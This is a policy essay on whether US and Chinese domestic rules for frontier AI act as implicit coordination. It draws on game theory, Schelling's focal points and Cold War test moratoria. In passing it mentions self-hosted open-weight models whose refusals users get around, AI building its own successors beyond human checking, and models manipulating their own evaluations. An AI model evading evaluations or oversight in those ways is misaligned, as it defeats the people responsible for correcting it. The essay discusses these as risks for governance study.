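# US and Chinese domestic AI safety rules as implicit coordination

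## Who regulates advanced AI in the United States and China

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable AI models are in the United States and China. Each government makes its own safety rules for those companies, and no treaty links the two sets of rules. Even so, each country's rules might affect both countries. A Chinese requirement that holds back a Chinese model eases the pressure on American developers to hurry, and an American requirement can do the same for Chinese developers. Suppose California makes a company publish how it tests for dangerous abilities, and Beijing makes a company pass a security check before launch. Would those two rules together restrain the race between the countries, or would each only improve safety at home?

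The US and Chinese governments may each be holding back while watching whether the other does the same, which would make their rules a form of implicit coordination. They may instead have reached similar rules separately, for domestic reasons, or the rules may be too weak for the similarity to matter. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the rules apply to, who makes them, and how close the two countries' developers are.

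### Frontier models and frontier risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are the leading American families. The best-known Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM.

"Near the limit" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers often use training compute instead, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Developers can calculate training compute before training begins, which isn't possible with tests of ability. But compute is only a rough guide to ability. xAI's Grok 3, released a month after R1, scored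 within a point of it on Epoch's capability index but used nearly ninety times the compute. A legal threshold set between their compute totals would cover Grok 3 but not R1.

Anyone who has an AI model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, while their Chinese rivals more often release theirs as open-weight models. Publishing the weights makes outside testing easy. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US Commerce Department, downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own machines. Publication also makes safeguards fragile, since users who host a model themselves can get around the refusals its developer built in. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (虎嗅网, 2026) summarises for Chinese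 readers a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that once a Chinese company has published a model, the US government cannot control it at the model level.

Frontier risks are the large-scale harms that the most capable models could bring about, and there are chiefly three.

- **Help with weapons of mass destruction.** CAISI put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, which answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models in the same test. CAISI scored willingness and detail, not accuracy, so the result is evidence of weak refusals and not of skill at making weapons.
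- **Major cyberattacks.** The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one run out of ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder.
- **Loss of human control.** Here the usual example is still a prospect: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can check them. Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the two governments' AI bureaucracies, expects Washington and Beijing to take this up only "in the most optimistic scenario", after cyber and biological misuse.

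### Who makes the rules, and which of them bind

Neither country has one agency in charge of frontier AI. The main bodies, and the force of what they issue, are these:

| Body | What it issues | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Congress | Statutes | Yes, but it has passed none specifically for frontier models |
| White House | Executive orders, policy plans | Orders bind federal agencies; they reach companies only through powers that a statute already gives |
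| Commerce Department | Export-control rules and licences | Yes |
| CAISI, within Commerce | Tests, published assessments, agreements with developers | No |
| State legislatures | Statutes | Yes, for companies within the state's reach |
| **China** | | |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | "Measures" (ministry-level rules), security assessments, filings | Yes |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial plans, technical standards, some rules | Rules do; plans and most standards do not |
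| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Export controls and other trade measures | Yes |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research plans, funding, research-ethics rules | Ethics rules do; plans do not |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Standards, a safety framework | Mostly no |

Congress could bind every AI developer in the country but has so far left the subject mostly to older law. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June 2026 exchange among China specialists, calls the result "the light and uneven discipline of preexisting law and policy". The US statutes that specifically target frontier developers come from the states, beginning with California. Presidents have acted by executive order. The June 2026 order set up classified testing of models' hacking ability, but developers can decline to take part.

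The Commerce Department has some of the weakest tools for regulating AI and some of the strongest. CAISI, which is part of the department, has voluntary arrangements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. The department's export controls are law, and companies that break them face penalties. According to Asia Society, Commerce used its export regulations in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Since 19 November it has also required licences when Chinese companies use large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. Binding federal powers therefore mostly control who in other countries gets chips and models, and have much less to do with how carefully American companies train their models.

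Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both systems, in which the people who know how to test frontier models have little power over them, and the people with power mostly can't test them. CAISI illustrates the gap in the United States. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. Its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, which fits a different part of its brief. CAISI explains that the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency also has testing expertise, and has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

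In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most control over AI. Companies must go through its security assessment and filing before offering a generative AI service to the public, and this is the main checkpoint in the Chinese system. The CAC developed as a regulator of online content, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. That background matters for interpreting Chinese "safety" rules, where the word covers political content as well as weapons or cyberattacks.

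The other ministries have narrower roles. MIIT oversees the industry and its technical standards. MOST directs research funding, and one of its vice ministers has represented China at international AI safety meetings. MOFCOM can restrict exports and trade, although the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, can override it in sensitive cases. TC260 wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version, from September 2025, is the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. The framework is not binding, but guidance of this kind can gain force if a regulator starts checking companies against it.

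China has no full counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that foreigners sometimes mistake for a counterpart. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not. Asia Society concludes that Beijing still lacks a frontier-risk evaluator with clear powers, which leaves it with strong authority over model releases but no single body of specialists to advise it on the most dangerous abilities.

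A ChinaFile contributor counts dozens of AI documents from Beijing, binding and non-binding, and few from Washington. The contributor points out that both governments are treating AI much as they treated the internet, with China using extensive rules about information and markets and the United States relying on lawsuits, existing agencies and voluntary measures. The number of documents does not measure restraint, because even extensive rules about content could leave a dangerous training run unregulated.

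### A lead of months and no agreement

American AI developers are only months ahead of Chinese ones, so a rule that delays a company by a few months can look like handing over the lead. This gives each government a reason to care what the other requires, whereas with a five-year lead Washington could slow its developers down without giving Beijing much thought. The two countries have no binding agreement on the matter. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Asia Society counts this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries have reached. An official dialogue in Geneva earlier that year lapsed after one round, and the agreement at the May 2026 summit to start another commits them only to talks.

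The lag between Chinese and American models is hard to measure precisely. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Estimates for the first half of 2026 fall on both sides of that average. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. It then found that GLM-5.2, from June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of half a year. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, where Chinese companies lead, with closed ones and found an average lag of four months since January.

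After Kimi K3 was released in July, the gap between Chinese and American models seemed for a few weeks to be closing altogether. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's front-end coding tests. The newsletter Interconnects more cautiously put the gap at perhaps three to five months. But a week after the release, the British and American testers' cyber results already showed K3 well below the best American models at developing working exploits.

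Some commentators measure the gap in percentages, and these look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had the top models 2.7% apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state press, gave about 3% in October as the lowest on record. Such figures depend a great deal on which tests go into them. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how:

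| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| Building working exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 |

Both models score near the maximum on the two older kinds of test, so those tests cannot show a gap between them. The American model scores nearly twice as high on the two harder kinds. PortBench is also CAISI's own unpublished test, so nobody can train for it. CAISI is a US government body with an official interest in the comparison, and Asia Society calls American assessments of Chinese models "sometimes politicized". However, Chinese observers have recently come to a similar view.

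In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models have pulled ahead again, the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index at the start of December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon have 62 each, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. The same Kimi model ranked fourth under the old version of the index, and part of its drop comes from a revision in late October that added harder reasoning, real software engineering and more unpublished questions. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer because what counts now is whether a model can carry out long and difficult work.

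There are also reasons to expect the gap to grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next flagship is behind schedule, according to people familiar with the matter. One of them partly blames better American defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. There is no good way to convert 18 index points into months, but overall the evidence suggests an American lead of several months, larger on hard tasks than on easy ones, that has probably stopped shrinking.

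In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that one should ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. That gap may be more relevant to mutual restraint than the present one. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, talent and data, and what it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar means. If the second part is large, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the US government could accept one without a Chinese commitment. If it is small, a few months of American caution could erase the US lead, and the US government would want to see China hold back as well.

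Judging whether the US and Chinese rules amount to coordination first requires a standard for what the two governments would have to do, and for what reasons. The history of arms control gives some idea of what such restraint depends on, since rivals matched some unilateral steps and ignored others. The next step is to examine the American and Chinese rules and the frontier risks that both cover. Where the texts are similar, the cause needs to be found, because copying, shared sources and common sense can all produce the same clause. A government can respond only to restraint it can see, so each side's view of the other's enforcement must then be checked. The final questions are whether the rules slow frontier development, whether either government has changed a rule because of the other's, and whether the agencies in the table could impose a real limit with their existing powers.

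## What would count as coordination without an agreement

American and Chinese AI rules would amount to coordination only if at least part of each government's restraint depended on the other's.

### Harmony, cooperation and discord

In *After Hegemony*, a study of how states cooperate when no single power dominates, Keohane (1984) distinguishes harmony, cooperation and discord. Governments are in harmony when each pursues its own interests without regard for the others and the results still suit everyone. They are in discord when each sees the others' policies as an obstacle and none tries to adjust. Cooperation is needed only when policies clash or could clash, and it happens when governments adjust their policies to what the others want or will probably want.

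Countries can adjust their policies to each other without talks. Keohane at first describes this adjustment as a process of negotiation, but he then allows that one country may move towards what another prefers, or soften a policy to spare the other some harm. So the United States and China could be cooperating without a treaty. Similar policies aren't enough to show that they are, because the policies can match without either country having adjusted to the other.

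Keohane's example is trade between friendly countries. Discord is the usual first result even though both countries gain overall, because the industries that lose from imports press their governments for protection. AI safety rules have a similar problem. Both countries would gain from fewer disasters, but the cost of a rule falls on particular companies, which can point to foreign rivals when they lobby against it.

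### Three reasons for the same restraint

Payoff tables make the difference between harmony and cooperation more exact. Suppose two governments must each either restrain their AI developers or let them race. The numbers below rate each outcome for one government, and the rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between them matter.

| Harmony | Rival restrains | Rival races |
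|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 3 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Here restraint is better whatever the rival does (4 beats 2, and 3 beats 1). A government would have these preferences if it thought careless development would mostly hurt its own people or its own chances of re-election. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. A president who slowed AI to please those voters would be showing independent restraint and would not need to know what Beijing was doing.

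| Assurance | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

In an assurance game, each government's best outcome is joint restraint and its worst is restraining alone, so each wants to do what the other does. Two outcomes are stable, one in which both show restraint and one in which both race. The governments can get stuck in the race even though both would prefer joint restraint.

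| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a government scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both governments therefore race and score 2 each, although they would score 3 each if both held back.

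If the two governments face the same choice repeatedly, though, restraint can be the better choice even here. Suppose each government shows restraint until the other races, then races in every later round. Racing first gains a government 1 point in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses it 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d), which at least cancels the gain when d is at least 1/2. The threat of permanent racing is weaker if a single round could settle the contest, as it might if AI began to build its own successors.

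Someone who saw only that both governments were showing restraint could not tell which table applied. The governments' statements wouldn't help much either. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out an argument often heard in discussions of AI safety, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. A government in an assurance game would argue this if it expected little of China, and a government in a prisoner's dilemma could use the same argument as an excuse. Their behavior would differ only if China did slow down, in which case the first would slow down too and the second would speed ahead.

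In the assurance game, the choice depends on how likely the rival is to restrain. Call that probability p. Restraining gives 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 4p on average. Racing gives 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which comes to 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good when

4p ≥ p + 2, that is, when p ≥ 2/3.

A government with these payoffs should therefore hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that its rival will too. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

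A country that restrains instead of racing loses 2 points if its rival races and gains 1 point if its rival restrains. The threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain, or 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. If the loss were only 1 point, the threshold would fall to 1/2, and if it were 4 points, the threshold would rise to 4/5. If an American slowdown also slowed China, a possibility that tilmanr and Schaeffer raised, the American loss would be smaller and the threshold lower.

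### Tacit bargaining and focal points

Two governments that both want to hold back must still settle on which actions to avoid. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) studied how people settle on the same choice when they cannot talk. He asked a few dozen people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if neither knew the other's plans. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. People pick it because it stands out and each expects the other to expect it.

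Focal points also work when interests conflict, a situation Schelling called tacit bargaining. In one puzzle, two commanders each wanted as much territory as possible without a fight, and each had to choose a line on a map for his troops to occupy. They would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Of the 45 people who played, 28 chose the river on the map. The other 17 drew almost as many different lines.

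Schelling concluded that tacit limits in war must differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree". Armies in the Second World War kept to "no gas", where "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, extends the idea to peacetime. Without any agreement, a state can do something, or stop doing it, and continue only as long as its rival does the same. Schelling counted the unwritten pause in nuclear testing at the time as arms control, because each side would probably have resumed if the other had.

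By this standard, a limit on training compute is a weak focal point. Powers of ten are easy to remember, and Schelling noticed that bargains often settle on round numbers, but there are many powers of ten to choose from. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²². "No release without a safety test" is more like "no gas", although each government would still need to know what the other counts as a test.

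One side can also create a focal point by announcing it. In another of Schelling's games, two players won money if they wrote down the same letter. One proposed R, and then the organiser cut off communication. R was worth $2 to the player who received the proposal, and another letter was worth $5, but eight out of nine such players wrote R. A government could likewise publish a limit and invite its rival to match it, which would be a reciprocal unilateral measure. But Schelling's players got nothing unless they matched, whereas a government that dislikes a limit can keep racing, so even a clear limit could fail. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

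### Five tests for the two countries' rules

Implicit coordination between the United States and China would have to pass five tests:

| Test | What would pass | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable shared line | Both governments limit the same thing, in terms the other can recognise | Their rules cover different risks under the same word, "safety" |
| A cause other than coincidence | One government adopts a rule partly because of the other's rule or likely reaction | Each arrives at a similar rule through its own politics |
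| Visible compliance | Each can check, at least roughly, whether the other's developers obey | Enforcement is secret, or leaves no trace abroad |
| Limits that bind | Developers delay, change or drop something they would otherwise have done | The rules describe what developers already do |
| Readiness to respond | A government would loosen its rules if the other did, or tighten them to match | It would keep the same rules whatever the other did |

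Independent restraint can pass most of these five tests. Two governments could publish clear, strict and well-enforced rules on the same risk, and one could have copied the other's wording because it was well drafted. That would be policy diffusion, and it would make both countries safer. But it would lack readiness to respond, the hardest of the five to observe because it concerns what a government would do in circumstances that may never come up. The best evidence is a change of policy on one side followed by a change on the other. A clear public statement that a limit is conditional would also be some evidence. A government that intends to respond but never lets its rival know gives the rival no reason to hold back.

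Official denials are weaker evidence against implicit coordination than they seem. Schelling thought that the United States and the Soviet Union might well keep nuclear weapons out of a limited war, even though both often denied that such a limit was possible. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported in September that China's minister of state security had listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. The rejection described in the headline makes a Chinese slowdown less likely, but how Beijing treats its developers would be better evidence.

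### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Coordination might be too much to ask for at present. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. Under his proposal, each country would keep advancing AI while reducing its risks, because its own national security requires it, "regardless of what the other does". The most important decisions would be domestic. The proposal combines independent restraint with an exchange of information.

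One aim of the exchange is to make both countries' systems safer. Even the leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so Sheehan cares less about whether the two countries adopt the same measures than whether both get better at safety. Officials could share warnings of new threats and ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operator's control. Unofficial meetings could handle less sensitive subjects. Sharing tests carries a risk, because knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability, so that a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. Where the details are too risky to share, the two sides could discuss testing in general terms.

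Sheehan expects that each country can learn from the other. Technical research on frontier safety is more established in the United States, while China has spent four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing that, in Sheehan's view, did not dramatically slow innovation. Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy that system, much of which conflicts with American values on free speech and state power.

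The other aim is for each government to know more about what the other is doing. Without that information, leaders will assume that their rival is sacrificing safety to win. Sheehan does not expect talks to produce trust, and the Americans can't just believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". But a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem, which gives the Americans some basis for predicting what China will do.

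These two aims are in some tension. If each government would act regardless of the other, learning about the other's precautions would not change its own. But Sheehan expects that knowledge to calm the race, which can happen only if leaders respond to what they believe about their rival, as they do in the assurance game. The proposal makes most sense if some precautions are worth taking alone and others are not. Governments could adopt the first kind in parallel, and what they learned about each other might eventually bring them closer to the 2/3 threshold they would need to reach for the second.

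Sheehan insists that the United States should reject any Chinese offer to do more on safety in return for looser American export controls on chips, because safety takes a sustained effort that nobody makes as a half-hearted concession. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) also argues for keeping safety talks separate from economic competition, and cites a Chinese concern that supports doing so. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology.

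Salib takes the opposite view on bargaining and wants Washington to use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual slowdown. Which of them is right depends on what Washington wants from China. Pressure might secure a cap on the size of training runs, which inspectors could measure, but it is much less likely to make a laboratory search thoroughly for dangers it would prefer not to find.

Sheehan admits that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. Under the proposal, a binding agreement would be welcome but not required. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump has since said he and Xi agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He said this in November, the day after the two met in Shenzhen. China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

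### The case for binding, verified limits

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta think only a verified global halt is acceptable. They do not expect developers to learn how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, before someone builds it. They estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years, until the next country caught up.

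Their argument implies a different payoff table. If nobody can control superintelligence, getting there first could be as disastrous as getting there second, so a government that believed this would need no assurance from its rival before it stopped. But stopping would achieve little while other governments believed otherwise. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on enforcement. Their proposed treaty would set a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have made training DeepSeek's R1 illegal. It would also ban keeping more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites, and restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that sensitive information might be exposed.

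Wagman, a fellow at Harvard who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants a narrower pact. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models trying to manipulate their own evaluations, and would slow or pause specified kinds of development when those signs appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the penalties heavy enough, that each government does better by complying. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty that cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2 would be enough to create an assurance game. The threshold in that game is again 2/3, so the governments would still need good evidence about each other.

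Much of the disagreement with Sheehan is about how much a country would have to give up to take the necessary precautions. If better testing and security are enough, each country has sufficient reason to adopt them on its own. If safety requires holding back a more capable model for months, a country that leads by only months would find that very hard to do alone. Belfield proposes a way to get from domestic rules to verified ones. Governments would first make their own developers report large training runs, and later require them to get approval before starting a run and before releasing a model. An international agency would then check each country's system, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. This would make chips a reward for safety, which is close to the trade that Sheehan rejects. The scheme would also work only while frontier training needs scarce chips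 and enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

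## How unilateral steps were matched in arms control

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tried several times to restrain each other by acting first and negotiating later, if at all. The other side responded to some of these reciprocal unilateral measures within days and never responded to others.

### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought the arms race itself showed that unilateral conciliatory steps could work. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported that he told a Harvard disarmament group that every military move in the Cold War provoked a military reaction, so the two powers were already responding to each other and might reciprocate a conciliatory move too. Osgood developed the idea into a strategy, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT), in his book *An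 Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

A government following GRIT begins with a small concession. It announces the step in advance, invites a response without insisting on one, and carries it out on schedule. The next concession is larger if the rival does something comparable, but the government can reverse its concessions if the rival takes advantage. Osgood wanted the steps to be easy for the rival to check and spread over several fields, so that no single part of the country's defences became weak. The government would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. Bunn (2013) writes in *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* that the ideal first step is small enough not to endanger security but large enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed.

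The threshold for restraint doesn't depend on the size of the step. In the assurance game, with 2 points to lose and 1 to gain, the threshold was 2/3. A step one-tenth the size would risk 0.2 points to gain 0.1, and the threshold would still be 2/3. But a smaller step would let the government test the rival's response at less risk. If the rival responds, the government can be more confident of a response to the next step, when more is at stake. GRIT therefore suits two governments that would both prefer joint restraint but doubt each other. A rival that always prefers to race would take the concession without reciprocating, unless it feared losing later ones.

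### Nuclear testing from 1958 to 1963

Nuclear testing was the first area in which the United States and the Soviet Union could try matching each other's unilateral steps. The two countries and Britain held 231 tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents. Fallout from the tests alarmed people around the world. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both went ahead with series they had already planned, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

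President Eisenhower had meanwhile offered to suspend US testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open, provided that the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped. None of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing without a treaty or inspectors. At the talks, the main dispute was over underground explosions, which could look like small earthquakes on a seismometer. The Americans and British pressed for an international inspection system, and the Soviet side suspected that the inspectors would be spies. Eisenhower's pledge not to test ran out at the end of 1959, after which he promised only to give notice before testing. Moscow promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised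 nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, with barely two days' warning. In about two months it set off dozens of bombs, including the largest in history, equal to about 50 million tons of TNT. Such a series takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have been preparing it while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later and atmospheric testing the following April. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

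In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. This halt was much easier to check than Eisenhower's earlier one. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far outside the country responsible, so neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory.

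Kennedy's team had informally consulted the Soviet side before the speech, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard project on US–Russian relations. The Soviet government made no formal announcement, but it also held off testing. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and within a month and a half they completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

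Negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty because talks on inspections had stalled. According to an official history in the LBJ Library (2025), Khrushchev had offered to allow two or three inspections, but the Soviet Union withdrew the offer after the signing. Testing then moved underground. The United States carried out 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992, by the official count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), and most of them came after the treaty. The exchange of 1963 largely ended the fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

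"The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, treats the months from the speech to Kennedy's death in November as a trial of Osgood's theory and traces the steps each side took. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming American broadcasts. Khrushchev announced that it would also stop building strategic bombers. At the United Nations, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending observers to Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to the status of Hungary's delegation. An American wheat sale and a UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit followed in the autumn.

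Etzioni concluded that the experiment supported the theory, because the Soviet Union answered American gestures and tension fell. He also recognised that both sides gave up little. The United States had recently completed a large test series and needed time to study the results, and the Soviet bombers would probably have been retired anyway. He noted that the exchange had slowed before Kennedy's death. The administration worried that public hopes were rising too fast, West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching.

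A single episode can't show how much the unilateral steps contributed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, so they might have reached a treaty even without Kennedy's speech. Bunn gives Kennedy's initiative more of the credit and criticises Etzioni for missing the steps that continued under President Johnson.

### The fissile-material cuts of 1964

Johnson's main step was to cut production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. In January 1964 he reduced American production of enriched uranium by a quarter, ordered four plutonium reactors closed, and challenged other countries to follow. In March he privately proposed to Khrushchev that they make a joint announcement. Khrushchev was slow to reply, and on 17 April Johnson wrote again that he would announce a further cut in three days and would like to mention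 parallel Soviet action.

In an *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev agreed to make a statement on the same day and promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors. He declined to give a figure for uranium because he wanted to base the Soviet cut on the combined production of all NATO countries, and he didn't know France's plans. He called the approach "mutual example" and suggested using it for troops as well. The Soviet Union would reduce its forces in East Germany if the United States reduced its permanent forces in West Germany.

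Johnson's announcement was more specific. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, he ordered a four-year reduction that, combined with earlier cuts, would lower plutonium production by 20% and enriched uranium production by 40%. Britain joined with its own statement. The Chinese government, by then hostile to Moscow, said the Soviet Union had been deceived.

Nobody inspected any of this. *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a State Department volume of declassified papers, records that Johnson had offered to let inspectors see one of the American reactors that was closing. That would have proved little about the production that continued. Without a Soviet figure for uranium, the Americans couldn't have said what would count as a violation.

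Moscow had already rejected a stricter proposal, a verified end to all production of fissile material for weapons. According to Burr's (2010) collection of declassified papers, *We can't go on the way we are*, the Soviet Union was behind and would not accept a halt until it had caught up. The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin asked why his country should agree when the Americans had been producing the material for five years longer. Eisenhower had supported a halt partly because it would preserve the American lead. More recently, Pakistan has objected to a production ban because its stockpile is smaller than India's. Salib expects China to take the same view of any AI slowdown that would keep it in second place.

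The 1964 cuts avoided this problem because each government chose its own number. But the United States already had more material than it needed, so its cut would have made sense whatever Moscow did. Johnson said publicly that the country shouldn't keep producing more material just to provide jobs.

### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union for four months, announced that it would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined in. President Reagan declined. His officials complained that the Soviet Union had rushed through a series of tests beforehand and that the United States couldn't reliably detect cheating. They also wanted to keep testing to check existing warheads and develop new weapons.

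Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt to nuclear testing several times while the United States carried out roughly twenty tests. To address the complaint about cheating, in July 1986 he let scientists working with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This didn't change Reagan's mind, which suggests that verification was not the main obstacle. The United States tested again on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing three weeks later.

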